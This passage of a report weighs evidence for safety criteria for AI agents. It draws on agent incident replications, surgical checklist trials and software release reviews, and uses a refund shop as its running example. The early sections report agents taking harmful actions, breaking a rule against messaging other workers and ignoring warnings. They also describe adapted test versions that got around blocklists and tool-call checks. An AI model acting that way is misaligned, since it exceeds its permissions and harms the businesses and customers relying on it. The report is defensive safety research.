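- In 12, no model repeated the harm. Most of these reports leave out the conversation that led up to the harmful command.

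The 21% shows that models have stopped making some mistakes, so a checklist based on old incidents will include hazards that newer models avoid. But if five models cause no harm in 15 sessions, that is limited evidence of safety, because the true rate of harm could still be about 20%.

The team then tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It caused harm in 12% of incident sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same 63 replications. The comparison leaves out 30 replications because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies and 15 because of a setup error. The newer model avoided some mistakes that most of the earlier models made.

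Running all the replications on one model costs between $0.54 and $47, depending on the model's price, and building a new one costs a few dollars. Even a small shop could therefore repeat the relevant ones whenever its supplier changes the model. It could also build its own pair of test scenarios. In the first, a customer asks for a refund that the shop has already paid by phone, and only the finance system shows the payment. In the control, the refund hasn't been paid. If the agent pays in both, the customer in the first scenario is refunded twice, and the shop knows it has to connect the finance system's records to those the agent uses.

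### What approval, restricted access and warnings changed

About half of the replications also ran with safeguards taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. For many of these, the team wrote an adapted version that tried to get around the safeguard, for example by putting forbidden data at an address that a blocklist did not mention. Adding up the results for the five models gives:

| Safeguard | Harmful sessions | With an adapted version |
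|---|---|---|
| A simulated user confirms the action | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Software tracks where data came from and limits where it can go | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |
| Checks on tool calls, such as allowlists, spending caps and restricted credentials | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Instructions or labels addressed to the model, or a second model that monitors it | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 |

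The rows cover different incidents, so the table does not give a fair comparison of the safeguards. The 135 sessions with confirmation come from only about nine settings, each run three times by each of five models, so the rule of three would give too low an upper bound on the failure rate.

The simulated user approved only actions requested in the task and, unlike a person, did not get tired. An employee who catches 15 of 20 wrong refunds, as in the earlier example, would miss a quarter of them. Confirmation may also stop useful work. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any safeguard. The other four models finished a larger share with confirmation than without, so it remains unclear whether confirmation reduces task completion.

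The risk of harm also depends on what exactly a person approves. One replication involved a tool whose maker changed it after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval applied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it applied to a digital fingerprint of the tool's description, which software checked at every call. A shop that lets employees approve "the refund for order 5120" should likewise void the approval if the amount or the payment account changes afterwards.

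Wang and colleagues recommend keeping production credentials in an account that the agent can't use, but they count restricted credentials among the checks on tool calls and don't report the effect of separate credentials by itself. The best evidence for separation comes from matched controls like the one for Replit, where giving the tests their own database eliminated the harm.

For warnings, the team took the 7 to 11 replications that each model had repeated most often and changed one thing at a time:

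| Change | Sessions with harm, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A neutral note of the same length as the warning | 83–98% |
| A safe method is available, but the task doesn't mention it | 67–100% |
| The user's message repeats the rule | 67–80% |
| A note states the hazard but not its consequence | 58–82% |
| The task names the safe method | 17–60% |
| A warning after each tool output names the hazard and its consequence | 2–62% |

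With the full warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 sessions, so for that model a well-timed sentence nearly always prevented harm. Another model still caused harm in 62% of sessions. In 22 of its 49 harmful sessions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took the harmful step even though the warning was in its context.

The shop could add such a warning to the order lookup: "This order was refunded on 3 March. Paying again will send the money twice." Adding it takes almost no work, but somebody has to know about the hazard first. If the shop can detect a second refund, it can also block the payment in code.

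Repeating a rule had little effect, and a larger simulation with 100 agents is consistent with that finding. Half of the agents lacked a key they needed, and a rule forbade them from messaging other workers. Thirty-nine of those 50 still posted on a shared message board.

### The criteria ranked by evidence

Research on ordinary computer security provides evidence on criteria that the replications did not isolate. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) reviews 18 field studies of organisations and finds that reducing the attack surface, which means closing off unneeded access, was the strongest intervention overall. Having backups made no measurable difference to whether ransomware victims paid the ransom, but being able to recover did. Of the firms that could recover, 65% paid, compared with 84% of those that could not. The ability to recover is therefore a better criterion than the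 existence of backups, as PocketOS also found.

The ranking below orders criteria by the strength of the evidence that meeting them reduces harm, so a low-ranked criterion may still be important. Figures without a named source come from Wang and colleagues.

| Rank | Criterion | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent can't reach live data or credentials that its task doesn't need | Harm disappeared in matched controls; wrong targets caused 23 of 72 real incidents; Teleport's survey and the field studies agree | No separate result for restricted credentials |
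| 2 | A person approves consequential actions | No harm in 135 sessions; unchecked authority caused 21 of 72 real incidents | An ideal approver, and no attempts to get around the approval |
| 3 | Software tracks untrusted and private data | No harm in 141 sessions, and little in adapted versions | Few settings |
| 4 | Code checks tool calls against fixed limits | Harm in 4% of sessions | Harm in 28% when the action took another form |
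| 5 | Tools warn of known hazards and their consequences | Less harm for all five models | Up to 62% harm remained, and the team must know the hazard |
| 6 | The team has tested rollback | Indirect, from ransomware victims | No comparison of agents with and without it |
| 7 | Written instructions forbid the action | Harm stayed at 67–80% when the user repeated the rule | Tested, with little effect |

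Approval has been tested more directly, but restricted access comes first because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Restricting access can't help when the task itself requires the dangerous permission. A refund agent, for example, has to be able to issue refunds, so the second and fourth criteria matter more for it.

The fourth criterion depends on what the code checks. Most of the adapted versions succeeded because a check matched the form of an action, such as a particular web address. The shop limits refunds on an order to what the customer paid. This rule applies to the effect of the action, so rewording the email doesn't get around it.

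The table leaves out a named owner, complete logs, a register of agents and staff training because nobody has tested how they affect harm from agents. They may still be worthwhile. Without logs, for example, the shop couldn't measure most of the other criteria.

The ranking also relies heavily on one team's work and one kind of agent. Of the 199 eligible incidents, 67 involve coding agents and only five involve customer-facing agents. A shop can be fairly confident that an agent should not have credentials for the whole database, but there is little evidence about refunds.

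### A study that would settle the matter

A convincing study would start before the incidents. A platform that hosts thousands of agents, or a group of insurers, could run it as follows:

1. Enrol agents at launch, including the ones that later cause no trouble, and fix the definition of an incident in advance.
2. Test which criteria each agent meets instead of asking its developers.
3. Introduce one safeguard, such as approval of payments, for different customers at different times, in random order. Everyone gets it eventually, and those still waiting serve as the comparison.
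4. Count consequential actions as well as agents, because an agent that pays 50,000 refunds has more chances to fail than one that pays 50.
5. Have people who don't know which agents had the safeguard decide what counts as an incident, and record the size of each loss.

The second step matters because people often misunderstand what their safeguards cover. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) examines 30 public episodes with coding agents and concludes that showing users what each safeguard covers would have helped more than making the safeguards more reliable, which would not have fixed most of the failures. The field studies of computer security also found that how a company implemented a control mattered more than whether it had one.

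Serious incidents are rare, so a study of whether a safeguard prevents them has to be large. If a safeguard halved the yearly risk from 2% to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If they also counted smaller failures, such as wrong refunds that an employee corrected, and the safeguard cut the share of agents affected from 20% to 10%, about 200 per group would be enough. The smaller study would be faster, but its results would apply to serious incidents only if whatever reduces small errors also reduces large losses.

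Insurers already do something similar for computer security. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) compares companies' answers about their controls with their later insurance claims. It reports that each 25% increase in the share of computers with attack-detection software was associated with a further 10% drop in the likelihood of a breach. This is only a correlation, but the study includes companies with and without claims and measures how widely they had deployed the software.

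Insurance for agents could produce the same kind of data. The start-up AIUC told Fortune (2025) that it would track where insured agents go wrong, and that insurers can require certain steps for certification. These plans conflict unless AIUC phases in the requirements, because if every insured agent has to meet a criterion from the first day, there are no insured agents without it to compare against.

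## What the surgical checklist trials show

Hospitals have tested a surgical checklist by introducing it to different groups in random order and measuring how much harm occurred. Nobody has yet done this with a safeguard for AI agents. The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008, and a decade later facilities in 70% of countries reported using it, according to Lifebox's *Checking In On The Checklist*. Studies disagree about the checklist's effect, and the possible reasons matter for deciding how far to trust a checklist for agents.

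### Three pauses

The checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud during three pauses. The table follows the version tested in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009).

| Pause | Who speaks | What they confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in, before anaesthesia | At least the nurse and an anaesthesia professional | The patient's identity, consent, procedure and marked surgical site; a working oxygen monitor; allergies; the risks of breathing problems and heavy blood loss |
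| Time out, before the first cut | The entire team | Everyone's name and role; patient, site and procedure; the surgeon's, anaesthetist's and nurses' concerns; antibiotics within the past hour, if needed; the right scans on display |
| Sign out, before the patient leaves the operating room | The nurse, then also the surgeon and anaesthesia professional | The procedure as recorded; needle, sponge and instrument counts; specimen labels; equipment problems; concerns for the patient's recovery |

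Most items on the surgical checklist take only a few words to complete. Haynes and colleagues say that only the oxygen monitor and the antibiotics require significant resources. All eight hospitals in their study already had both but used them inconsistently.

### Eight hospitals, before and after

Haynes and colleagues studied eight hospitals, ranging from large ones in London and Seattle to a rural one in Tanzania. Between October 2007 and September 2008, they followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

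A before-and-after study compares the same hospitals at two times, which rules out permanent differences between hospitals as an explanation. Other changes between those times could still explain the result. If surgery was already getting safer, deaths would have fallen without the checklist. Haynes and colleagues reply that the study took less than a year, which is a short time for such a trend to reduce deaths that much.

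The teams may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect). The results were similar whether or not a data collector was in the room, but a team can know about a study without seeing an observer. Haynes and colleagues concede that this effect is hard to separate from the checklist's.

The improvement seems to have had different causes at different hospitals. At one, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, which probably explains why infections of the surgical wound fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. At another, teams were already completing, for 94% of patients, all six of the safety steps that the study measured. That share didn't change, but complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better communication may be the reason, but so may a trend or the Hawthorne effect.

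### 101 hospitals in Ontario

From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals, in the three months before and the three months after each hospital introduced its checklist. Deaths in hospital or within 30 days of surgery went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, changes small enough to be due to chance.

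This is also a before-and-after study, so it can't rule out a trend. But surgical outcomes tend to improve over time, which would make a checklist look better than it is. The study's main strength is that it includes virtually every hospital that operates on Ontario's population, regardless of the hospital's results. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications afterwards and three had significantly more. Readers would have seen only successes if just those six had published their own studies.

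The checklist may have reduced deaths even though the result could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. A 20% fall would mean about 150 fewer deaths among the 106,370 operations in the later period. The data are compatible with a worthwhile benefit, but not with deaths falling by nearly half, as they did in the eight hospitals.

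### A randomised trial in Norway

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) used a stepped-wedge design, which staggers the introduction in random order and would also suit a study of agents. After three months without the checklist, five surgical specialties in two hospitals introduced it one after another, three to four weeks apart. A general trend towards safer surgery would also have reduced complications in the specialties that were still waiting, so this design can separate such a trend from the effect of the checklist.

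In the main result, complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the 11.5% covers only the 2,263 operations in which the team completed all three parts of the checklist. The rate for all 3,083 operations after the checklist was introduced was 12.4%. This figure is fairer because teams may be most likely to skip a checklist when a patient is in trouble, and excluding those patients makes the checklist look more effective than it is.

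Together, the two figures imply a complication rate of about 15% in the 820 operations where the team skipped some or all of the checklist, still well below 19.9%. Partial use may have helped, or something else may have changed. The mix of operations did change, because orthopaedics started using the checklist first. Its share rose from 33% of the operations without the checklist to 55% of those with it, and orthopaedic patients have far fewer complications than heart and chest patients. After Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, urgency, the patients' health and other factors, the odds of a complication were still about twice as high without the checklist.

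The trial randomised only five specialties, which is its weak point. Operations within a specialty share surgeons and wards, so their outcomes are correlated, like those of repeated test runs on one email. Haugen and colleagues did not calculate that correlation, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than they report. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be due to chance.

| Study | Deaths | Complications | Compliance | Who recorded it |
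|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, 8 hospitals | 1.5% → 0.8% | 11.0% → 7.0% | All six measured steps for 57% of patients | Data collectors and surgical teams |
| Urbach and colleagues, 101 hospitals | 0.71% → 0.65%, could be chance | 3.86% → 3.82%, could be chance | At least 98% after June 2010 | The hospitals |
| Haugen and colleagues, 5 specialties | 1.6% → 1.0%, could be chance | 19.9% → 12.4% | All three parts in 73% of operations | Operating-room nurses |

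### Recorded and observed compliance

The hospitals that reported the highest compliance showed the least benefit. One explanation is low fidelity, meaning that teams ticked the checklist without carrying it out properly. Ontario's hospitals reported their own figures, and the ministry published each hospital's results, which gave hospitals a reason to report high compliance. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* summarises an editorial that Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, wrote about the study.

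Observers elsewhere have found large gaps between recorded and actual use of the checklist. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) contrasts high compliance in British hospitals' audits with weaker performance under direct observation. Observers recorded whether teams attempted the time out and the sign out in 294 operations. They also judged the quality of the time out, which a ticked form does not show, by whether the team communicated every item and whether everyone was present and took an active part.

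*Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) found poor adherence to individual items at a children's hospital and attributed this to the way the hospital had introduced the checklist. In *Relationship between operating room teamwork, contextual factors, and safety checklist* (Singer, Molina and Li, 2016), trained observers in operating rooms saw teams carry out the checklist as intended in only 3% of cases. Teams completed more of it when the surgeon supported it and when leadership and communication were good.

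It is harder to show that following the checklist more closely would have saved lives in Ontario. *Surgical Checklist Implementation Project*, by Mayer, Sevdalis and Rout, found that in five British hospitals the odds of a complication were more than 40% lower when the team completed the whole checklist, which happened in 62% of cases. Partial completion brought no such benefit. Urbach and colleagues cite a similar result from a Dutch hospital. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients whose teams completed it and 57% higher for those whose teams didn't use it at all.

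Skipping the checklist can't have raised the odds of death by 57%, so most of that increase in the Dutch data probably reflects which patients the teams skipped it for, such as people who needed surgery at once. The same selection would make completed checklists look more effective than they were. Low fidelity to the checklist is a plausible explanation for Ontario's result, but nobody observed those operations to find out.

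### Other explanations for the conflict

Ontario's teams may have needed more time to adopt the checklist, but that is a weak explanation by itself for their results. *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist* (Rogers, Kao and colleagues, 2014) reports that the share of fully correct checklists rose from 0% to 19% and then 61% over three yearly periods. Urbach and colleagues began counting three months after each introduction, when many teams may still have been learning. But Haynes and colleagues began in the first week and found a large effect, and Urbach and colleagues found similar results when they tried longer and shorter intervals.

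Ontario's patients also started at lower risk. About 61% had outpatient procedures, and one operation in five was on the eye. Mayer and colleagues likewise saw no apparent benefit for low-risk patients. A low starting risk limits how many lives a checklist can save, but it doesn't explain why deaths didn't fall by half. Ontario's emergency patients had a 4.5% risk of death, three times the starting rate in the eight hospitals. That risk fell by only about 9%, which could again be chance.

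A checklist's effect may depend more on what a hospital already does than on how ill its patients are. A reminder to give antibiotics on time can achieve much more where teams do so for 30% of patients than where they already do so for 95%. Urbach and colleagues used administrative data, which don't show how often Ontario's teams took such steps before the checklist was introduced.

The studies also differed in how much help came with the checklist. Each of the eight hospitals had a local leader, support from management and information about its own weaknesses. In Ontario, hospitals did not need formal team training before public reporting began, although 97 of the 101 ran an educational or other programme. Urbach and colleagues point out that the studies that found large effects, apart from the one by Haynes and colleagues, had combined the checklist with extensive team training or used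 a much longer checklist.

None of these explanations accounts for all the results. The Norwegian trial is the best evidence that the checklist itself can reduce complications, while Ontario's experience suggests that a reporting requirement achieves much less. The evidence that the checklist reduces deaths is weaker, because the study that found a large fall was the least able to rule out other causes.

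### BetterBirth: better practice, the same outcomes

Patients may not do better even if observers confirm that staff follow a checklist more closely. WHO also has a Safe Childbirth Checklist, with 28 practices such as washing hands and measuring blood pressure. The BetterBirth trial, published in 2017, tested it in 60 matched pairs of health facilities in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. Researchers randomly chose one facility in each pair to receive the checklist and eight months of coaching. A trend would affect both facilities in a pair, so this design addresses the main weakness of a before-and-after study, which can mistake a trend for an effect of the checklist.

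The trial also measured fidelity properly, using independent observers who watched 4,888 births in 15 of the pairs. Two months into the programme, birth attendants carried out 73% of 18 essential practices in the facilities with the checklist and 42% in the others. At twelve months, four months after the coaching ended, the figures were 62% and 44%.

Outcomes hardly differed with and without the checklist and coaching programme in India. Among about 157,000 births, the mother or baby died or the mother had a severe complication in 15.1% of births with the programme and 15.3% without it. Stillbirths and deaths in the first week came to 47 per 1,000 live births in both groups, according to Harvard Gazette's *Checklist and coaching program in India markedly improved childbirth care*.

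One possible reason is that the programme provided no clinical training, money or supplies apart from paper copies of the checklist. A birth attendant who is reminded to check a baby's breathing may still not know what to do if the baby isn't breathing. Attendants also left out more than a quarter of the practices even at the programme's peak. Use of the checklist at admission then fell from 57% of observed births at two months to 17% at twelve months.

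The newest large analysis had mostly similar results. *The World Health Organization Safe Childbirth Checklist on Essential Birth Practices* (Kaplan, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) pooled BetterBirth with randomised trials in Indonesia and Pakistan. Facilities with the checklist carried out 3.6 more of 15 essential practices, but deaths didn't differ overall. About 95% of the mothers and babies came from BetterBirth, the Indian trial, so the pooled analysis is not much of an independent check on that trial's results.

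The exception was in the months when observers were present, when facilities with the checklist had 9.8 fewer stillbirths per 1,000 births than the comparison facilities. Kaplan and colleagues take this as a sign that the checklist helps where conditions allow staff to follow it. The comparison facilities had observers too, so observation alone can't easily explain the difference. But the result comes from a small part of the data, and the confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 18.5 fewer stillbirths, so it justifies studying observation further but doesn't prove that observed checklists save lives.

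The BetterBirth result means that a team can show with good evidence that its agent meets a criterion and still have as many incidents as before. Suppose the shop shows that its agent looks up the refund policy before 99% of payments, up from 70%. If the policy page is out of date, the number of wrong refunds may not change.

### What carries over to agents

The pause before a step that is hard to reverse transfers most directly. For the refund agent, the three surgical pauses have close equivalents:

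- **Before the agent opens a case.** Software checks the customer's identity and the agent's credential.
- **Before the payment.** The policy check described earlier applies its rules, and an employee confirms larger refunds.
- **Before the case closes.** Software compares the payment provider's record with the agent's reply. The provider should show exactly one payment, for the amount that the customer was told.

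The last pause resembles the count of needles and sponges at the end of an operation. It comes too late to prevent a wrong payment, but it would catch an agent that promised money after a time-out or paid twice, so the shop can still contact the customer the same day.

The shop should also name a person who can block a refund and pause the agent, although the case for this rests on reasoning because these studies don't test it. Urbach and colleagues mention a checklist coordinator, often a nurse, who determines whether the team has completed the checklist, but they don't say that this person may halt the operation. An employee who only records that the agent skipped a check would likewise have no stated authority to stop it.

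Some hospitals use software to make the checklist hard to skip. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes a system in which staff can't continue documenting a case until they have ticked every item of the time out. Compliance has been essentially 100%. The hospital has had no operations on the wrong patient or body part since, but such errors are too rare for this to be strong evidence that the system prevents them. A checklist on a large shared screen raised the share of cases with every item completed from 2.1% to 86.3% in a study covered by OR Manager's *Aviation-style, large-screen computerized checklist operated by anesthesia provider improves performance* (2020).

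Software can't make a surgeon listen, even if it requires someone to tick every box on the checklist. An agent's checks are easier to enforce because many of them concern facts a computer can verify, such as whether an order is eligible.

Observed use matters for both the agent and the employees who supervise it. An "eligibility checked" entry in the agent's log is self-reported compliance, like Ontario's figures. The record of the tool call and its result is closer to observation. For employees, the shop could log whether they opened each order before clicking "approve". If the approval records show 100% review but employees opened only 60% of the orders, the shop should use 60% as the review rate.

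### What does not carry over

Surgical teams use their checklist at every operation, whereas software teams use a readiness checklist once per release. The surgical trials are therefore better evidence for checks before each refund an agent issues than for a list that managers sign before launch. None of the trials tested whether hospitals that passed an inspection before opening had fewer deaths.

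Haynes and colleagues suggest that introductions and briefings may also have contributed to the benefit in surgery, since they can improve teamwork. Introductions would not help an agent work with a payment system. The closest equivalent is a conversation between the people responsible for the agent, such as the developer who knows what changed in the new version and the support employee who knows which customers complain.

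Hospitals also count outcomes. Haynes and colleagues used standard definitions of complications and followed patients for up to 30 days in hospital, and the Norwegian team took deaths from a public register. Agents have no shared definition of an incident and no register that covers them all. The shop will hear from customers whose refund was too small, but rarely from those who received too much. It would have to audit a random sample of cases to count both kinds of error and the valid claims the agent refused.

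The shop has one advantage over a hospital, because refund errors are far more common than deaths and much less serious. It could divide its products into five groups and introduce employee approval to one group every three weeks, in random order, as the Norwegian hospitals did with their specialties. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong payments from 4% to 2%, it would need to audit about 1,140 emails with approval and as many without, or more if errors cluster by product. At 2,000 emails a month, it would receive about 7,000 in 15 weeks.

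## What software release practice shows

Software companies have long used checklists and reviews to decide whether a release is ready. The evidence on whether these help comes from surveys and public records, not from randomised trials like those in surgery.

### Google's launch reviews

Google counts any new code that changes what users see as a launch, and has made up to 70 launches a week, according to its *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*. In 2004 it set up a small full-time team of launch coordination engineers to review launches. The team is part of Site Reliability Engineering, the department that keeps Google's services running, so its members have more reason to care about reliability than about the launch date. They audit the product, tell its developers what to fix, and sign off once they consider the launch safe.

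Google's launch checklist pairs questions with actions. For example, if a service stores data, its developers have to set up backups, and the entry links to instructions. *Launch Coordination Checklist* reproduces the version from about 2005, which covers what happens when a machine dies, how the team would restore its data and who monitors the monitoring system. One entry warns developers not to crash the mail servers by sending themselves alerts, presumably because this had happened before.

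Such a list can easily grow too long. For a time, Google required a vice president's approval for each new question. It later replaced that requirement with two rules. Each question needs evidence that it matters, ideally from a previous launch disaster, and each instruction must be concrete, practical and reasonable for developers to carry out.

The shop has had no launch disasters of its own, so it would have to draw on other companies'. The PocketOS deletion is a reason to ask, "Can the agent read a credential that could delete live data?" The shop would then scan the agent's files and move any such key to an account the agent can't use. Few of AWS's 150 practices could pass the first rule as published, because AWS lists them without supporting incidents.

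A checklist based on past disasters can miss new kinds of risk. Google had this problem before it launched Android, because it could fix a bug in Gmail within hours or days but couldn't fix one on customers' phones that quickly. The launch engineers asked mobile specialists which existing questions still applied and what was missing.

Reviews also take time. One engineer handled 350 launches in three and a half years, or about two a week, and a new engineer needs about six months of training. Google therefore gave low-risk launches an almost trivial checklist. A launch qualified if, for example, it added no server programs and increased traffic by less than 10%. By 2008, 30% of reviews were for such low-risk launches. That test would not suit the refund agent, because changing one sentence in its instructions adds no program or traffic but could affect every refund.

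Google admits that these efforts were not enough, and that by 2009 launching a small new service had become notoriously difficult. Kirsch (2017) explains in *Reliable Launches at Scale* that the company later turned the checklist into a self-service tool.

### Production readiness reviews

Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* describes a more thorough check, the production readiness review, which a reliability team carries out before it takes over running a service. In the basic version of the process, the service has already launched. One to three engineers study its design and recent incidents and write a checklist for it. They might ask whether an update affects too much of the system at once, or whether monitoring covers every failure that users can see. They then work with the developers on improvements and train the rest of their team before it gradually takes over.

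The reviewers have a strong reason to be thorough because their own team will have to deal with any problem they miss. The shop could create the same incentive by letting the employees who handle complaints about wrong refunds decide whether to accept the agent.

A review typically took two or three engineers two or three quarters, and Google never had enough engineers to do them. It responded by building proven solutions into shared software, so that new services would meet many of the requirements from the start.

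Google's account is better evidence of how to run reviews than of how much they help, because Google doesn't compare outage rates for services with and without a review. The account also describes earlier practice, since a completely rewritten edition of *Site Reliability Engineering* covers how the company works today.

### The ML Test Score

In 2017, Breck, Cai and colleagues, in *The ML Test Score*, turned Google's experience with machine-learning systems into 28 tests, seven each for data, the model, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and sharing the documented result, and a full point if a system runs it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals. An invented team might score as follows:

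| Section | Tests run by hand | Automated tests | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Model | 3 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Infrastructure | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Monitoring | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The section scores average 4.4, which would fall in the band that Breck and colleagues consider appropriate for mission-critical systems. But the actual score is the lowest section score, 1, which they interpret as a warning of possible serious holes in reliability. Taking the minimum prevents a team from making up for poor monitoring with good data tests. Naik and colleagues cite this rule as a precedent for the gates in AgentStripes. A disadvantage is that improving the infrastructure tests won't raise the score while another section scores lower.

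Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams about the tests and found that no test was used by more than 80% of them. Even experienced teams found gaps when answering the questions. One team discovered a thousand-line file of untested code that prepared its model's inputs. Another realised that it would not notice if its worldwide service started giving poor results in a single country.

Teams didn't necessarily adopt the most important tests first. Few checked whether their model received the same kind of data in use as in training, although mismatches had caused many teams problems in production. Many did try new models on a small share of traffic first, usually because their release software made this easy. One team without such software tried it once and found it so painful that it vowed never to do it again.

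The interviews show that a checklist can help a team find what it has overlooked, but they don't show that teams with higher scores have fewer failures. Breck and colleagues calibrated the score bands against several of Google's systems and people's impressions of them, not against later incidents.

Many of the 28 tests assume that a team trains its own model, which the shop doesn't. Others, such as practising rollback when there is no emergency, fit the refund agent well. Breck and colleagues also recommend checking quality separately for each important group of cases, for example by limiting a group's error rate to 5% and the change in that rate since the last version to 1%. The shop could apply such limits to partial returns or gifts. But if its test set contains only 40 partial returns, a single failure changes their error rate by 2.5 percentage points, so checking the 1% limit would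 require a much larger set.

### Approval by people outside the team

Many companies require a change advisory board or a senior manager to approve significant changes to live software. In a survey of almost 1,000 professionals by DORA, a research programme on software delivery, respondents whose organisations had this rule were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers (*Accelerate State of DevOps*, 2019).

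DORA defines performance by how often a team releases software, how long a finished change takes to reach users, how quickly the team restores service after a failure, and what share of changes cause failures. The first two measure speed, and waiting for a board's approval slows releases almost by definition. The figure of 2.6 therefore doesn't establish that outside approval makes software less reliable.

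DORA also looked at failures separately and found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. In one sentence, DORA calls the two "negatively correlated", which would mean that formal approval went with fewer failures, but this contradicts the surrounding argument and is probably a slip. The data supported DORA's hypothesis that additional approvals lead to larger, less frequent releases, which fail more often.

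Releasing changes in batches can make releases fail more often even when the code is no worse. Suppose each change has a 5% chance of causing a failure. If a team releases changes one at a time, 5% of its releases will fail. If it saves up 12 changes for a monthly board meeting, 46% of its releases will contain at least one faulty change, and the team will have 12 changes to investigate after a failure instead of one. In DORA's data, low performers typically reported that 46 to 60% of changes failed, compared with 0 to 15% in the other groups. Some of that gap may reflect the size of their releases.

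The survey has several limits:

- Respondents estimated their own failure rates, and a team with poor monitoring may not know how often its changes fail.
- As in Teleport's survey, they described the safeguard and the failures together, so boards created after a run of failures would make approval look less effective than it is.
- DORA's margin of error of 3% would hold only for a random sample of the profession. Half the respondents were in North America, and 38% worked in the technology industry.
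- Finding no evidence of a benefit is weaker than finding evidence that there is none.

DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 survey. It recommends that a colleague review each change during development, with automated tests and monitoring to catch faults early, and that high-risk changes get additional scrutiny. The board can then focus on coordinating teams and on decisions such as whether to accept more risk for an earlier launch. Explaining the existing process better may also help, since respondents with a clear process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the best-performing group.

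DORA objects to boards that review software changes partly because people far removed from a change may not understand its consequences. Kosli, a software company, quotes a UK Financial Conduct Authority finding that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed. That rate could mean that the boards were lenient or that teams submitted only well-prepared changes.

DORA's findings are relevant when the shop changes the agent itself. They are not evidence against having an employee approve refunds, because the employee decides on one payment and can look up the order, while a board decides on a release that may contain many changes. When the shop does change the agent, a colleague who knows the refund policy could review each new instruction, and the test suite could run automatically. Management would need to approve only high-risk changes, such as a new model or a rise in the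 limit from $200 to $500.

### Do better-scoring packages have fewer vulnerabilities?

*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) is probably the closest anyone has come to testing whether a software checklist predicts incidents. It compares OpenSSF Scorecard ratings with published vulnerabilities in 2,422 packages from npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python code. The Scorecard is a free tool that automatically rates open-source projects from 0 to 10 on practices such as code review, and combines the ratings into a weighted average.

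They found that packages with better scores had more vulnerabilities, not fewer as they had expected. Each additional point on the overall score was associated with about half a vulnerability more. A package that scored 7 would have about two more than one that scored 3, a large difference when most packages had only a few.

The overall score was also a poor predictor, explaining 4% of the variation between packages (R²). Three models that used the individual practices explained between 9% and 12%, and a fourth did slightly worse than predicting the average for every package. Most of the differences between packages therefore had other causes or came from flaws in the data.

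One possible explanation is that well-maintained projects find and report more of their vulnerabilities. Suppose package A has 10 vulnerabilities and its developers report eight, while package B has 40 and its developers report four. Package A will have twice as many reported vulnerabilities despite being much safer. Public records can omit most of a project's vulnerabilities. Zahan and colleagues cite a study that found 1,047 in OpenMRS, a medical records system, when the public record listed 11.

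Zahan and colleagues don't claim to have proved this explanation. The packages averaged 72 million downloads, and popular software attracts more people who look for flaws, whatever its developers do. The tool covered the previous 90 days of activity, while the vulnerabilities had accumulated over years, so a project may have introduced code review in response to an earlier flaw. All 2,422 packages also had at least one known vulnerability, so the study can't show whether good practices help a project avoid vulnerabilities entirely.

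A larger study, *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025), found instead that higher scores went with fewer vulnerabilities. It examined 146,951 npm packages and adjusted for their age, size, downloads, and numbers of contributors and dependencies (other packages they rely on). It counted only vulnerabilities that were still open, including those in dependencies.

The two results are compatible. A well-kept project may find many flaws and fix them quickly, and so have many past vulnerabilities on record but few open ones. But the newer result may be partly circular. Scorecard's overall score includes a check for open vulnerabilities, and Zahan and Williams don't report removing it. If they left it in, a package with many open vulnerabilities would get a lower score for that reason alone. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because they interpret a coefficient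 from a logarithmic model as a count of vulnerabilities.

Their analysis of individual practices avoids the circularity. Together, the practices explained 38% of the variation in open vulnerabilities. Among the five most informative practices, branch protection, active maintenance, fixed dependency versions and a declared licence were associated with fewer vulnerabilities. Code review was associated with more, which Zahan and Williams attribute to reviewers finding more flaws. A licence seems unlikely to prevent vulnerabilities, so some of these practices are probably signs of a careful team rather than causes of safer code.

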